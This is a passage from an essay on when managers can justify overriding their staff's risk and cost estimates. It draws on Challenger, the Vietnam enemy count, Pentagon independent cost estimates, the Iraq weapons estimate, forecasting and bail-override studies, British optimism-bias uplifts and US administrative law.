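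If Thiokol's engineers had filed their estimate with NASA on the afternoon before the Challenger launch, their managers could still have reversed the recommendation that evening, but the formal record would have included the engineers' estimate as well as Kilminster's fax.

### Whose figures, and how to combine them

Staff often disagree, and a manager may want one number, but combining their estimates can hide how far apart they are. NASA engineers put the odds of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100, and managers put them at 1 in 100,000. The ordinary average of those estimates is about 1 in 200, while the geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is about 1 in 3,200. The two results differ by a factor of about 16, and nobody at NASA is known to have believed either figure. If a calculation needs a single figure, the staff can supply one, but they should print the separate estimates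 and the method of combining them beside it.

Whether staff should sign their estimates is a harder choice. Named authors can answer questions, and readers can judge what they know. But junior staff may adjust a number that their boss will see with their name on it, and people who hear a senior colleague's figure first tend to move towards it. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, deals with this by collecting figures anonymously, showing everyone the results and letting them revise. AI developers face the same choice when they survey their own staff about what a model can do. A reasonable compromise is to collect individual figures anonymously before any discussion, publish them all, and have a named team leader sign to confirm that none are missing.

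An independent team can also make a second estimate. The staff who built a system know it best, but they may want the project to continue, and their careers may depend on the person asking for the estimate. Malone, Snyder and Snyder (2025), in *Cost Estimation*, list sources of bias that the US Government Accountability Office warns cost estimators about, including over-optimism, groupthink, dominating personalities and pressure from management. They also warn estimators not to "back into a solution", which means starting from the answer somebody wants. An independent team feels less of that pressure but knows less about the system, so it needs full access to the project's records. If the two teams still disagree after comparing their estimates, the organisation should keep both. Pushing them to agree can do more damage than the disagreement, as US intelligence agencies found during the Vietnam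 War.

### The enemy count in Vietnam

In 1967 U.S. intelligence agencies were trying to agree on how many enemy fighters were in South Vietnam. General William Westmoreland's command in Saigon counted just under 300,000. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, had concluded from captured documents that this was far too low. The documents listed about 50,000 guerrillas and militia in Binh Dinh province, where the military had counted about 4,500. By that summer the CIA put the national total at roughly 500,000.

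Much of the gap came from part-time village militia. Harold Ford, a retired CIA officer, describes the bargaining over them in *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* (1998). In August General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, cabled Washington to propose leaving the militia out of the estimate. His military argument was that they were poorly armed home guards who did not take part in offensives. He also warned that a higher total would lead the press to "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion". George Carver led a CIA team to Saigon in September and cabled home that Westmoreland seemed to have given something "tantamount to direct order" that the total must stay under 300,000.

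Richard Helms, the CIA's director, wanted an agreed estimate, and within days Carver accepted a compromise. The estimate Helms issued in November put the military total at 223,000 to 248,000, made up of 118,000 regular troops, 35,000 to 40,000 support troops and 70,000 to 90,000 guerrillas. It listed 75,000 to 85,000 political organisers separately and gave no current number for the militia. According to its text, the militia might have numbered about 150,000 in early 1966 and had shrunk since.

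Together, these add up to 448,000 to 483,000, not far below the CIA's original figure. But a hurried reader would compare the new count of 248,000 at most with the old count of nearly 300,000 and conclude that the enemy was getting weaker. Most of the apparent fall came from the agencies changing their definition of the enemy between the two counts.

The military's argument about categories had some merit, because counting a teenager who guards a village together with a soldier in a regular battalion can also mislead. The CIA's analysts answered that the militia laid many of the mines and booby traps that killed and wounded American soldiers. Reasonable people could have agreed with either side, and Abrams may have believed both of his reasons. But only one of those reasons was about the enemy, and the published estimate did not present either side's full case. Helms could have printed the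 CIA's 500,000 beside the military's 300,000 and explained that the militia made up most of the difference. The president would then have known that his advisers disagreed, and anyone who chose the lower figure would have had to do so openly.

No official overrode the CIA's estimate in writing, so responsibility is hard to assign. After the communists' Tet Offensive began in January 1968, the CIA reopened the argument over enemy strength. In 1982 a CBS documentary accused Westmoreland's command of conspiring to hide that strength, and he sued for libel. He dropped the case in February 1985, before the jury could decide it. The count of enemy forces may have mattered less to Tet than the documentary implied, since regular and guerrilla units carried out most of the attacks and the estimate had included both.

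### Independent cost estimates for US weapons

Congress has tried to stop this kind of bargaining over the cost of weapons. A military service that wants a new aircraft has good reason to hope it will be cheap, so a separate Pentagon office also examines the cost of the largest programmes. The president appoints the head of that office, the director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, with the Senate's consent. The law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation*, requires the director to give the defense secretary independent analysis and allows the director to take views to the secretary directly.

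PolicyRisk's *Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation* reproduces another section of the law, which sets out the director's duties. The director must conduct or approve an independent estimate before the department decides to start detailed development or production of a major weapon. The same duty applies before officials certify that a programme should continue after a critical cost overrun, and before they sign a construction contract worth more than $500 million. Another office may do the calculations, as long as the director approves the estimate.

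The U.S. Code's *Independent cost estimate required before approval*, as it stood in August 2025, bars officials from approving detailed development or production of a major weapon until they have considered an independent estimate of its full life-cycle cost. That estimate must cover development, purchase, construction, operation and the trained people the weapon needs, whoever pays for them. It must also examine alternatives that could reduce cost and risk. Fixing the categories in advance prevents the problem the Vietnam estimators had, because a service cannot make an aircraft look cheaper by leaving out its maintenance. The director may also see the services' own estimates and any records needed to check them, including classified and commercially confidential ones.

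Until December 2024, the ban applied to every milestone phase, including the early work of maturing a technology. Congress then narrowed it, so officials can now start that work without an independent cost estimate, though the director can still produce one. By the time an estimate becomes compulsory, a programme may have contractors, test results and supporters in Congress, all of which make it harder to cancel.

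A cost estimate's confidence level is the chance that the programme will cost no more than the stated figure. For example, estimators might think a ship has a 50% chance of costing $10 billion or less and an 80% chance of costing $12 billion or less, and recommend budgeting $12 billion. An official who budgets $10 billion instead might accept those odds and be willing to take an even chance of an overrun, which overrides the staff's judgment about how much risk to accept. Or she might claim to be 80% sure that $10 billion is enough, which overrides their estimate of the odds. If the file records only "$10 billion", nobody can tell which she meant.

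The Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009 required the Pentagon to disclose the confidence level behind a programme's baseline estimate, explain why it had chosen that level, and justify any level below 80%. As written, this was close to a model rule for overrides, but many programme reports to Congress used the same stock sentence, which said the estimate was about as likely to prove too low as too high. The Pentagon's cost office said precise confidence levels were difficult to calculate for such large programmes. Congress dropped the requirement in 2016.

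The U.S. Code's section on risk in cost estimates now requires a discussion of risk, its potential effect on cost and ways to reduce it, both in the document that approves the estimate and in the programme's next regular report to Congress. Under the section, estimates should be based, where practicable, on what earlier programmes cost, and should give "a high degree of confidence" that the budget will not need significant changes. Because the section sets no percentage, one official could accept 60% as a high degree of confidence while another insists on 90%.

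The official must consider the independent estimate but can choose another figure. Neither the section that requires the estimate nor the section on risk obliges her to explain why she departed from it. A later reader should be able to find the independent and approved figures, but may have to guess why they differ.

The law usefully separates the budget estimate from the target used in contract negotiations, so officials can bargain hard without lowering a cautious estimate. They may not use the budget estimate in negotiations, because it could reveal how much money is available. They must instead set a target based on what the contractor can reasonably achieve. Any money left between the two figures stays available to the programme, for example to cover later cost increases. Officials can move it elsewhere only if a cost estimate that the director agrees with shows that the programme does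 not need it.

The annual defence act signed on 18 December 2025 requires the director to work in line with the objectives of the whole acquisition system. Berger, Vera and Johnson (2026), in *National Defense Authorization Act for FY 2026 Emphasizes Reforms, Speed, and Efficiencies*, describe those objectives as giving the armed forces what they need quickly and as cost-effectively as practicable. The act also adjusted the dollar thresholds for major programmes, which affects how many need an independent estimate. It updated the cross-reference between the director's general duties and the section on cost estimates, so Congress evidently meant the estimating role to continue. The objective of speed could make a director less willing to hold up a programme while staff finish an estimate, although it doesn't require anyone to lower one.

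The rules may change again soon. The House passed the next annual bill 216 to 212 in July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), but a Senate vote to begin debate failed.

It is less clear how much bias the independent estimates remove. Malone and colleagues quote a 1993 RAND report in which researchers noted little quantitative evidence for the common belief that contractors and services deliberately estimate low to win money. Programmes can overrun because somebody lowered the estimate, because the engineers were honestly optimistic, or because the military asked for more equipment later. A second team helps most with the first cause, and with the second if it relies on the costs of past programmes. It can do little about requests the military has not yet made.

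### Dissent printed inside the estimate

American intelligence agencies instead publish one joint estimate, in which an agency that disagrees can print its objection. The best-known example is the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, which the agencies wrote in about three weeks while Congress was considering whether to authorise a war. Most of them judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it.

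The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research disagreed, and its dissent appeared under its own name. The bureau accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons, but wrote that the activities the agencies had detected did not "add up to a compelling case" that he was pursuing an integrated programme to get them. It declined to guess when Iraq might succeed. The other agencies had relied heavily on Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges that enrich uranium. The bureau agreed with Energy Department experts that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges, and it judged that Iraq more likely wanted them for artillery rockets. It also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

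American inspectors who searched Iraq after the invasion found that it had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. The bureau had been much closer to the truth, although it had not dissented from the judgement, also wrong, that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. Because the agencies printed the bureau's dissent with its reasons, anyone can still check which arguments were right, though one good dissent does not show that dissenters are usually right.

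The dissent did not change the decision, partly because few people saw it in full. In the rush, the drafters put the bureau's doubts about African uranium in a passage on the aluminium tubes, about 60 pages from the uranium claim. White House officials acknowledged in July 2003 that neither President Bush nor his national security adviser had read the whole estimate. The public version, released days before Congress voted, said that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but it did not name them and left out the bureau's broader objection. A Senate committee concluded in 2004 that removing such caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public. A dissent therefore needs to appear next to the claim it disputes, both in the full estimate and in any summary.

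Intelligence Community Directive 203 has set rules for US intelligence analysts since 2007. The current version, from 2015, is more detailed. Analysts must separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternative explanations and tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. They must also explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones. Under that last rule, the Vietnam estimators would have had to tell readers that the enemy total had fallen largely because they had stopped counting the militia.

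### Ranges and false precision

Many experts dislike putting numbers on judgements like these. A figure of 10% looks like a measurement even when it is closer to an educated guess, and a manager may trust it too much or attack it for being made up.

An estimate recorded in words can be too vague to compare with the final decision. In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to lead the CIA's estimating office, later asked his colleagues what odds they had had in mind when they agreed to the phrase. Their answers ran from 20% to 80%, so a later reader could not have told whether a manager had overridden the estimate. Directive 203 ties words to ranges, so that "likely" means 55–80% and "almost certain" means 95–99%. It also has analysts report separately how confident they are in the evidence, so that readers can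 distinguish a 60% estimate based on years of records from one based on a single informant.

Ranges can be falsely precise too. In the late 1960s Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa at Harvard asked students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true answers to various factual questions. The answers fell outside the ranges more than 40% of the time. Cost estimators often build a range by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each uncertain cost, adds up the values, and repeats the process thousands of times. Malone and colleagues caution that this may not catch every bias. For example, if every engineer has assumed that the new engine will work the first time, the simulation will produce a range around a figure that is too low. Estimators can address this by stating the assumption, so that a reader can ask what happens if it fails, and by checking old ranges against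 outcomes.

When staff can't give a number, as Boisjoly couldn't for Challenger's seals, they can still put an estimate on record. Without claiming anything they didn't believe, Thiokol's engineers could have written that cold made the seals slower to seat and that nobody knew by how much. A manager who wanted to launch would then have had to write that she knew better, or that she accepted a risk nobody could measure.

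Very wide ranges create the opposite problem, because almost any decision can fit inside them. In the earlier example, the break-even chance of a loss was 7.5%. If the staff's range is 8% to 12%, a manager who justifies going ahead on factual grounds has to claim the whole range is too high. If the range is 5% to 30%, she can assume 6%, go ahead, and say she followed her staff. The estimate should therefore include the staff's best single figure along with the range, and a manager who relies on a different figure should have to defend it even when it falls within the range.

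## Judging whether there are good grounds to depart from the estimate

A manager who wants to act against her staff's estimate usually has one of five grounds, each of which needs its own test. She may know something the staff did not. She may know that estimates of this kind tend to err in one direction. The plan may have changed since the staff studied it. She may accept their number but tolerate more or less risk than they would. Or she may think that waiting would do more harm than they allowed for.

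| Ground | What she should be able to show | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Information the staff lacked | A specific fact that bears on the cause of the risk and that someone else can check | The staff had already counted it, or it would look the same if they were right |
| A known bias in the estimate | Past estimates of the same kind, set beside what happened | There is no track record, or the staff have already corrected for the bias |
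| A changed plan | A firm change that affects the cause of the risk, and a new estimate | The change is only a hope, or it affects something else |
| A different view of acceptable risk | The staff's number left alone, the benefit, who bears the loss, and her authority to choose | She would refuse the same odds for a project she likes less |
| The cost of delay | What waiting would cost, who would pay, and how firm the deadline is | A short wait would be enough, or waiting does no harm of its own |

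### New information and the broken leg

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic argument for overriding a forecast. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone sensible would abandon that estimate on learning that he had just broken his leg. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that none appeared in the data used to build it.

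Most overrides rest on much weaker evidence than the broken leg in Meehl's example. A doctor can confirm the break, which makes the trip very unlikely, whereas the typical manager has a hunch that would shift the odds a little. Meehl was mainly defending formulas, and he worried that people who are free to look for exceptions will find far too many. Later comparisons have found formulas somewhat more accurate than experts on average, though not in every setting.

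A vaguer version of the argument is that every case is unique. Meehl quoted another psychologist, Gordon Allport, who objected that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so. Allport was right that one person can differ from the group, but a manager who argues only that her project is different has given no reason to think it safer than the others rather than more dangerous. She needs to name the difference and explain how it lowers the risk.

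She can also take the new fact to her staff and ask for a second version of the estimate, which was impossible with Meehl's formula. If they lower their 10% to 5%, she may not need to override anyone. If they had already counted the fact, she has avoided counting it twice. If they think it makes no difference, she knows which argument she has to answer. If she can't share the fact, for example because it concerns a confidential negotiation, she can put it in a restricted part of the record, where someone with the right access can check it later.

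### How strong the evidence has to be

Suppose staff put the chance that a system will fail at 10% and the manager puts it at 2%. The odds of failure are then 1 to 9 for staff and 1 to 49 for the manager. By Bayes' rule, evidence shifts the odds by a factor called the likelihood ratio, which here is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the system were safe than if it were going to fail. To move from the staff's estimate to hers, the manager needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 49 ÷ 9, or about 5.4.

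A good test could provide enough evidence to depart from the estimate. If safe systems always pass it, the test must catch at least about 82% of the systems that are going to fail. Repeated independent trials could also be enough. The decision-maker would need 17 clean trials in a row if a bad system would fail one trial in ten, and 169 if it would fail only one in a hundred.

The trials must resemble real use, and they must be new, because the staff's 10% estimate already reflects the old ones. For the water pump in the earlier example, another hundred bench tests in mild temperatures would be almost no evidence of how it would perform in a hard frost.

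A colleague's reassurance is usually weaker evidence than a good test. Suppose an experienced engineer approves 95% of the systems that turn out to be safe, but also half of those that later fail. She is 1.9 times as likely to approve a safe system as one that will fail, so her approval lowers the chance of failure from 10% to about 5.5%. Three such approvals would be enough to lower it to 2% if the engineers reached them independently. But if all three relied on the same test report, the manager has evidence closer to that of a single approval.

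Some evidence that sounds reassuring has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Thiokol's tests on cut O-rings are one example, because a cut ring could seal in those tests whether or not a cold ring would seat in time. The 24 successful flights Mulloy cited are another, because they were only about 1.3 times as likely under NASA management's odds as under the engineers'.

The manager can sometimes justify her decision with a ratio below 5.4. In the earlier example, the break-even chance of loss was 7.5%, and moving from 10% to 7.5% takes a ratio of only about 1.4. If 7% would justify the decision, she gains nothing by claiming 2% and makes her case harder to defend.

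These ratios are often guesses, and two people can disagree about them. But to estimate one, she has to ask how often the same reassuring evidence turns up for systems that then fail, a question that people who already want to go ahead can easily forget.

### What happens when people override forecasts

Most research on whether overrides improve accuracy concerns people who override statistical forecasts, not managers who override engineers. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), one of the largest studies, covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies, where planners could change the software's demand forecast for each product. In three of the four companies, the changes improved accuracy on average. Larger changes tended to help more, while smaller ones often made the forecast worse. Upward changes were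 much less likely to help than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction.

*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes how planners at these British companies changed the software's forecasts. Planners at a food manufacturer changed 91% of them. Many changes were tiny, as if the planners wanted to show they were doing their job. At the companies other than the fourth, a retailer, the changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. More than a third of the upward changes were in the wrong direction, as when a planner raises a forecast from 600 units to 650 and the company sells 580. If these companies had banned upward changes and kept the downward ones, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points.

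The authors suggest that large changes did better because making one takes nerve, so people mostly did it when they had reliable information. If so, a manager can't make a doubtful override more reliable by making it bigger. They blame the poor record of upward changes on optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. Optimism about risk leads to a lower estimate, so a manager who lowers her staff's estimate of the chance of failure probably deserves the same suspicion as a planner who raises a sales forecast.

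Upward changes at the retailer raised the average error from 32% to 65%, but its planners were choosing how much stock to hold so that the shops would rarely run out, not predicting sales. They might raise a forecast of 500 units to 550 as a precaution. That is a reasonable decision about risk, but they still called the result a forecast, and a colleague could easily have read it as the sales they expected. They also hadn't worked out how large a chance of running out was worth accepting. Fildes and Goodwin advise making the forecast first and adjusting separately for the costs of having too much or too little. A manager repeats the planners' mistake if she records a risk as 5% when she believes it is 10% but worth taking.

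More recent evidence is less favourable to the planners. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products. There was only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked, and they seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. Correcting the planners' figures for their usual bias made them more accurate, so an organisation that records its overrides may be able to correct the overriding figures as well as the original forecasts.

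### Judges who override bail scores

Bail judges' overrides are closer to a manager's decision about risk. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. For each defendant, a judge received a recommendation on whether to release them before trial and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. By law, judges could consider only these risks, and they often went against the recommendation.

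A judge might depart from the estimate because she reads a defendant's risk differently, or because she wants to release more people than the scoring system's designers did. The researchers separated these reasons by comparing each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they compared the misconduct rate among them with the rate expected if she had released the 80% with the lowest scores. If she had followed the algorithm's ranking and only wanted a different release rate, the two misconduct rates would match. Any gap therefore reflects how well she predicts misconduct.

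The comparison is missing data because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court assigned judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from the results of judges who released more people. Without that estimate, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by flipping a coin to choose their overrides. Angelova and colleagues reported the same main findings in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

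The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, for defendants who looked similar on paper. They had about as many years of experience, though far fewer had worked in law enforcement. The difference seems to lie in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey about setting bail, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

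*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, points out that the study covered only 62 judges, so the successful 10% were about six people. Six are enough to show that some overrides can add information, but too few to be confident about what makes someone good at overriding.

Studies in other fields are also mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which managers who more often overrode hiring recommendations ended up with worse hires, and another study in which most departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat were unjustified. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more.

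### What carries over to estimates made by staff

Overriding an estimate on factual grounds is harder to justify when the estimate comes from competent staff than when it comes from a formula. A formula leaves out unusual facts, such as a defendant having just found a place in a treatment programme when a bail algorithm assesses them. Staff can include many facts of this kind, such as a crack an engineer has noticed, so a manager is less likely to know something important about the system that they don't.

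Staff estimates also have weaknesses that formulas lack. The city had tested its bail scores against the records of thousands of defendants, while an estimate that a new pump has a 10% chance of failing may rest on the judgement of three engineers who have never seen one in use. They may also want the project to go ahead, or add a margin because they fear blame. A manager can reasonably trust such an estimate less than a tested score, but that alone does not justify lowering it, since the true risk could just as well be higher.

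The bail results should worry a manager who trusts her own judgement. The judges saw many defendants, yet most could not improve on the scores. A manager who makes a few large decisions a year gets less feedback and has no obvious way to find out whether she is like the 10% of judges who did improve on them. Her seniority is not much help, because experience did not distinguish the better judges.

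Always following the estimate is also risky. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, cites research by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied too much on algorithms when their own insight was more valuable, and too little when it was less valuable. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a finding by Sele and Chugunova that human monitors were less likely to step in when a recommendation was among the least accurate. If managers respond to staff estimates in the same way, they will fail to make some of the overrides that are most needed.

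People may also follow advice because it protects them. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The results fit the idea that judges expect less blame if a released defendant commits a crime when they can point to a recommendation. Similarly, a manager who agrees with her staff's estimate may have checked it, or she may want to share the blame if it is wrong.

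### When staff are too optimistic

A manager who knows how earlier estimates turned out can have reason to doubt a tunnel's estimated cost, even if she knows less about the tunnel than her engineers do. According to *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl found in 2002 that, after adjusting for inflation, rail projects cost on average 45% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, developed a remedy called reference class forecasting, in which planners start with the results of similar finished projects instead of adding up the parts of the new one.

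A British government report, *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, says planners may underestimate transport costs because they are honestly optimistic, because they intend to mislead, or because they have a financial interest in seeing the project built. A manager can correct the estimate without deciding which reason applies. But the reason matters for later estimates, because planners who understate costs on purpose can understate them further once they know that someone will add a fixed percentage.

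Britain made it routine to correct transport cost estimates for optimism bias. *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) set out percentages, called uplifts, for the Department for Transport to add to the estimates. Each type of project has a lower uplift, which gives a budget with an even chance of being enough, and a higher one, which gives a budget with an 80% chance.

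| Project | Uplift for a 50% chance | Uplift for an 80% chance | Budget if staff estimate £100m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% | £115m or £132m |
| Rail | 40% | 57% | £140m or £157m |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% | £123m or £155m |

The table separates the facts from how they are weighed. For the railway, the first £40m corrects the estimate. The other £17m reduces the chance of running over budget, and a minister can decide whether that is worth paying for without disputing anyone's forecast.

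HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* applies the same approach to other public projects, using the engineering firm Mott MacDonald's 2002 study of past overruns. The uplift on capital costs ranges from 4% to 51% for unusual buildings, such as specialist hospitals, and from 10% to 200% for equipment and software development. Appraisers start with the higher figure, which is the average past overrun at the outline stage, not the worst case.

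A project team can reduce the uplift only as far as it has dealt with the causes of overruns. In the Treasury's example, staff estimate that a specialist hospital will cost £100m, and the full uplift of 51% raises this to £151m. The team then hires only contractors who have built such hospitals before, uses a proven design, and deals with some of the other causes. Together these steps remove about 24% of the uplift, reducing it to 39%, so the estimate becomes £139m, plus about £0.9m for the steps themselves. The Treasury wants independent verification before anyone claims a reduction, so a manager who thinks her project is better run than most has to keep the full uplift until she can prove it.

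The current rules, in *The Green Book 2026* (2026), require an explicit adjustment for optimism at the start of an appraisal. Public bodies should base the size of the adjustment on their own past forecasting errors where they can, and use the Treasury's generic percentages if they have no such record.

These uplifts override estimates by rule. They have an advantage over a manager's personal correction because officials set the percentage before anyone knows which project it will help or hurt, and nobody has to accuse a particular team of wishful thinking. But an uplift based on an average can be badly wrong for a particular project, especially if the staff have already added their own margin.

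The manager also has to judge the direction of the bias from the record, because staff are not all timid or all optimistic. The Environmental Protection Agency's upper-bound estimates tended to be cautious, while British rail estimates tended to be optimistic. A few remembered cases are not enough, because even if estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low, three in a row will all be too high one time in eight. Cost estimates are fairly easy to check against the final costs of finished projects. But an organisation that makes a handful of decisions about rare disasters may never have enough outcomes to show that when its staff estimate a 10% chance, the true chance is usually 5%.

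### A changed plan, or a different view of the risk

An estimate applies to a particular plan. If the manager decides to install the new pump in a heated building, the engineers' 30% chance of failure in a hard winter no longer applies, so using a lower figure does not override them. But she needs a new estimate, because the heated building may have risks of its own. *The Green Book 2026* similarly says that appraisers of public projects may need to reassess which option is best when talks with suppliers produce significant new information.

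Managers are more likely to go wrong when they keep the plan and add a safeguard. Suppose the manager orders weekly inspections of the pump instead of monthly ones and halves the estimated risk to 5%. The lower estimate is a factual claim about inspections, and it is right only if the pump shows some sign of trouble at least a few days before it fails. The staff may know that it usually fails without warning. Because the lower estimate depends on the inspections, she should also make sure they will happen, for example by naming the crew and adding the inspections to its schedule.

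If the plan is the same and she accepts the 10% chance of loss, she can still override the staff because she weighs the benefit against the loss differently. One way to test her judgment is to work out the largest loss that would justify going ahead. For a benefit of 15, that is 150, since 10% of 150 is 15. The staff valued the loss at 200, so she has to explain why it should count for less or why the benefit should count for more.

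### What delay really costs

Deadlines are a common reason for going ahead against advice, and people often get the arithmetic wrong. On the staff's figures, going ahead is worth 15 − 20 = −5 on average, and cancelling is worth 0. Cancelling is therefore better even if missing the deadline means losing the whole benefit. The deadline can justify going ahead only if cancelling would cause more than 5 units of damage beyond the lost benefit, for example because the old pump is flooding the street.

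Often she could also wait and find out more. Suppose a month of tests would show for certain whether the loss will happen. She would then have a nine in ten chance of going ahead and gaining 15, and a one in ten chance of stopping and losing nothing, for an average gain of 13.5. The tests are worth waiting for unless the month costs more than that. If it does, and cancelling still costs nothing, she should cancel. Real tests are less certain, so they are worth less, and a test is worth nothing if she would go ahead whatever the result.

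She should also compare going ahead now with the shortest delay that would help. Mulloy worried about having to wait until April under a general rule against launching below 53°F. January afternoons in Florida are usually warmer than that, so the Challenger launch itself might have needed to wait only a few days.

Money already spent is no reason to hurry. *The Green Book 2026* tells appraisers to leave out sunk costs because no decision can recover them. It also recommends analysing whether a project can keep some flexibility, especially if it would be hard to reverse after the initial investment. The manager might install the new pump at one station out of twenty and keep the old pumps at the others until spring. If the new pump fails, she has only one station to repair, and if it survives a hard frost, the engineers can issue a new estimate using that evidence.

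## Writing the reasons

A manager with good grounds for an override still has to write them down so that someone who wasn't in the room can check them. Her record can be short because the staff's estimate is already on file. The table below shows a completed record for the water pump that her engineers thought had a 10% chance of failing in its first year. In this version, she disputes only what they expect in a hard winter.

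| Field | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate as staff gave it | 10% chance of failure within 12 months (5% in a mild winter, 30% in a hard one); one engineer of three says 20% | Softening the estimate to fit the decision |
| The part rejected | The 30% for a hard winter | A general complaint about caution that nobody can check |
| Kind of override | On the facts | Passing off a taste for risk as a forecast |
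| Reasons and evidence | Last winter another utility ran 60 of these pumps at −10°C, and two failed | Finding better reasons afterwards |
| The staff's reply | Two engineers now accept 5%; the third says those pumps also had new seals | Answering an argument the staff never made |
| Alternatives considered | A six-week cold test; keeping the old pumps for another year | Treating the choice as all or nothing |
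| Conditions | One station out of twenty until the review; monthly inspections by a named crew | Safeguards that everyone assumes and nobody carries out |
| What would reverse the decision | Any seal leak in a frost | Explaining away bad news |
| Review date | 1 March next year, after the first winter | A temporary exception that becomes permanent |
| Owner | Her name, her post and the rule that lets her decide | A decision that nobody answers for |
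| Time of signing | 10 March, 4.20 pm, before the order went to the contractor | Backdating |

Because she names the part of the estimate she rejects, a reader can check whether her evidence is enough. One winter in five is hard, and she accepts the engineers' 5% for the others, so the overall chance of failure stays below the break-even 7.5% as long as the chance in a hard winter is below 17.5%. Two failures in 60 is about 3%. A reader couldn't have checked this if she had written only that the estimate was too high.

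The engineers should write the reply themselves, because a manager who summarises it might leave out a remark she can't answer, such as the third engineer's about the seals. She can go ahead without an answer, but later readers should know that she did. Kilminster's fax before the Challenger launch included no reply from the engineers.

Stating in advance what would reverse the decision matters most when the same override recurs, as with Mulloy's six launch waivers. If his first waiver had specified how much seal damage would rule out another, he would have had to compare each returning booster with a limit he had already set. He could still have raised the limit, but he would have had to do so in writing.

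The owner's entry should state the source of her authority. Similarly, a British minister who wants to spend money against her senior official's advice takes responsibility by signing a formal direction. Bolinder (2026) argues that American judges should likewise decide whether an agency had the power to act before they examine its reasons.

### What American courts require

A manager can fill in every field and still give bad reasons. The most developed rules on what makes an official reason adequate come from US administrative law. They rest on a duty to engage in reasoned decision-making, which courts have applied for over a century (Pierce, 2026, *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*). The duty binds federal agencies, not private companies, but an organisation can apply the courts' tests to its own records.

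Under the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), a court can uphold an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave at the time. While the Commission was considering plans to reorganise a utility company, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares. Under the final plan, those shares would have become stock with a book value about three and a half times what the managers had paid. The Commission let other preferred shareholders convert their shares but made the managers give theirs up at cost plus 4% interest. It accepted that the managers had bought honestly, openly and at a fair price, but reasoned that principles the courts had already laid down barred people in such a position of trust from profiting from their purchases at all.

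The courts had laid down no such principle, so the reason failed. The Commission's lawyers then offered a better one, that managers control the timing of a reorganisation and the Commission knew from experience what that could lead to. Justice Frankfurter accepted that the Commission might have acted on that ground. But it hadn't, and judges could not make a policy judgement that Congress had assigned to the Commission. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, points out that courts are stricter with agencies here than with Congress or lower courts, whose decisions they will uphold for reasons nobody gave at the time.

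Justice Black complained in dissent that the Court was only making the Commission use more words. He had a point, since the Commission rewrote its reasons, reached the same result, and won when the case returned to the Supreme Court in 1947. The rule made the Commission argue the policy itself instead of leaving that to its lawyers, though the managers still lost their profit. A manager who thinks of a better reason in June for a decision she made in March can add a dated note, but a reviewer should still judge the decision by the reasons she gave in March.

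Even a reason given on time fails if it doesn't connect the evidence to the choice. In 1977 the US government ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts, a measure its road safety agency expected to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. Most carmakers planned to use belts that owners could detach. In 1981 the agency concluded that so many people might detach them that it couldn't count on any benefit, and it withdrew the whole requirement.

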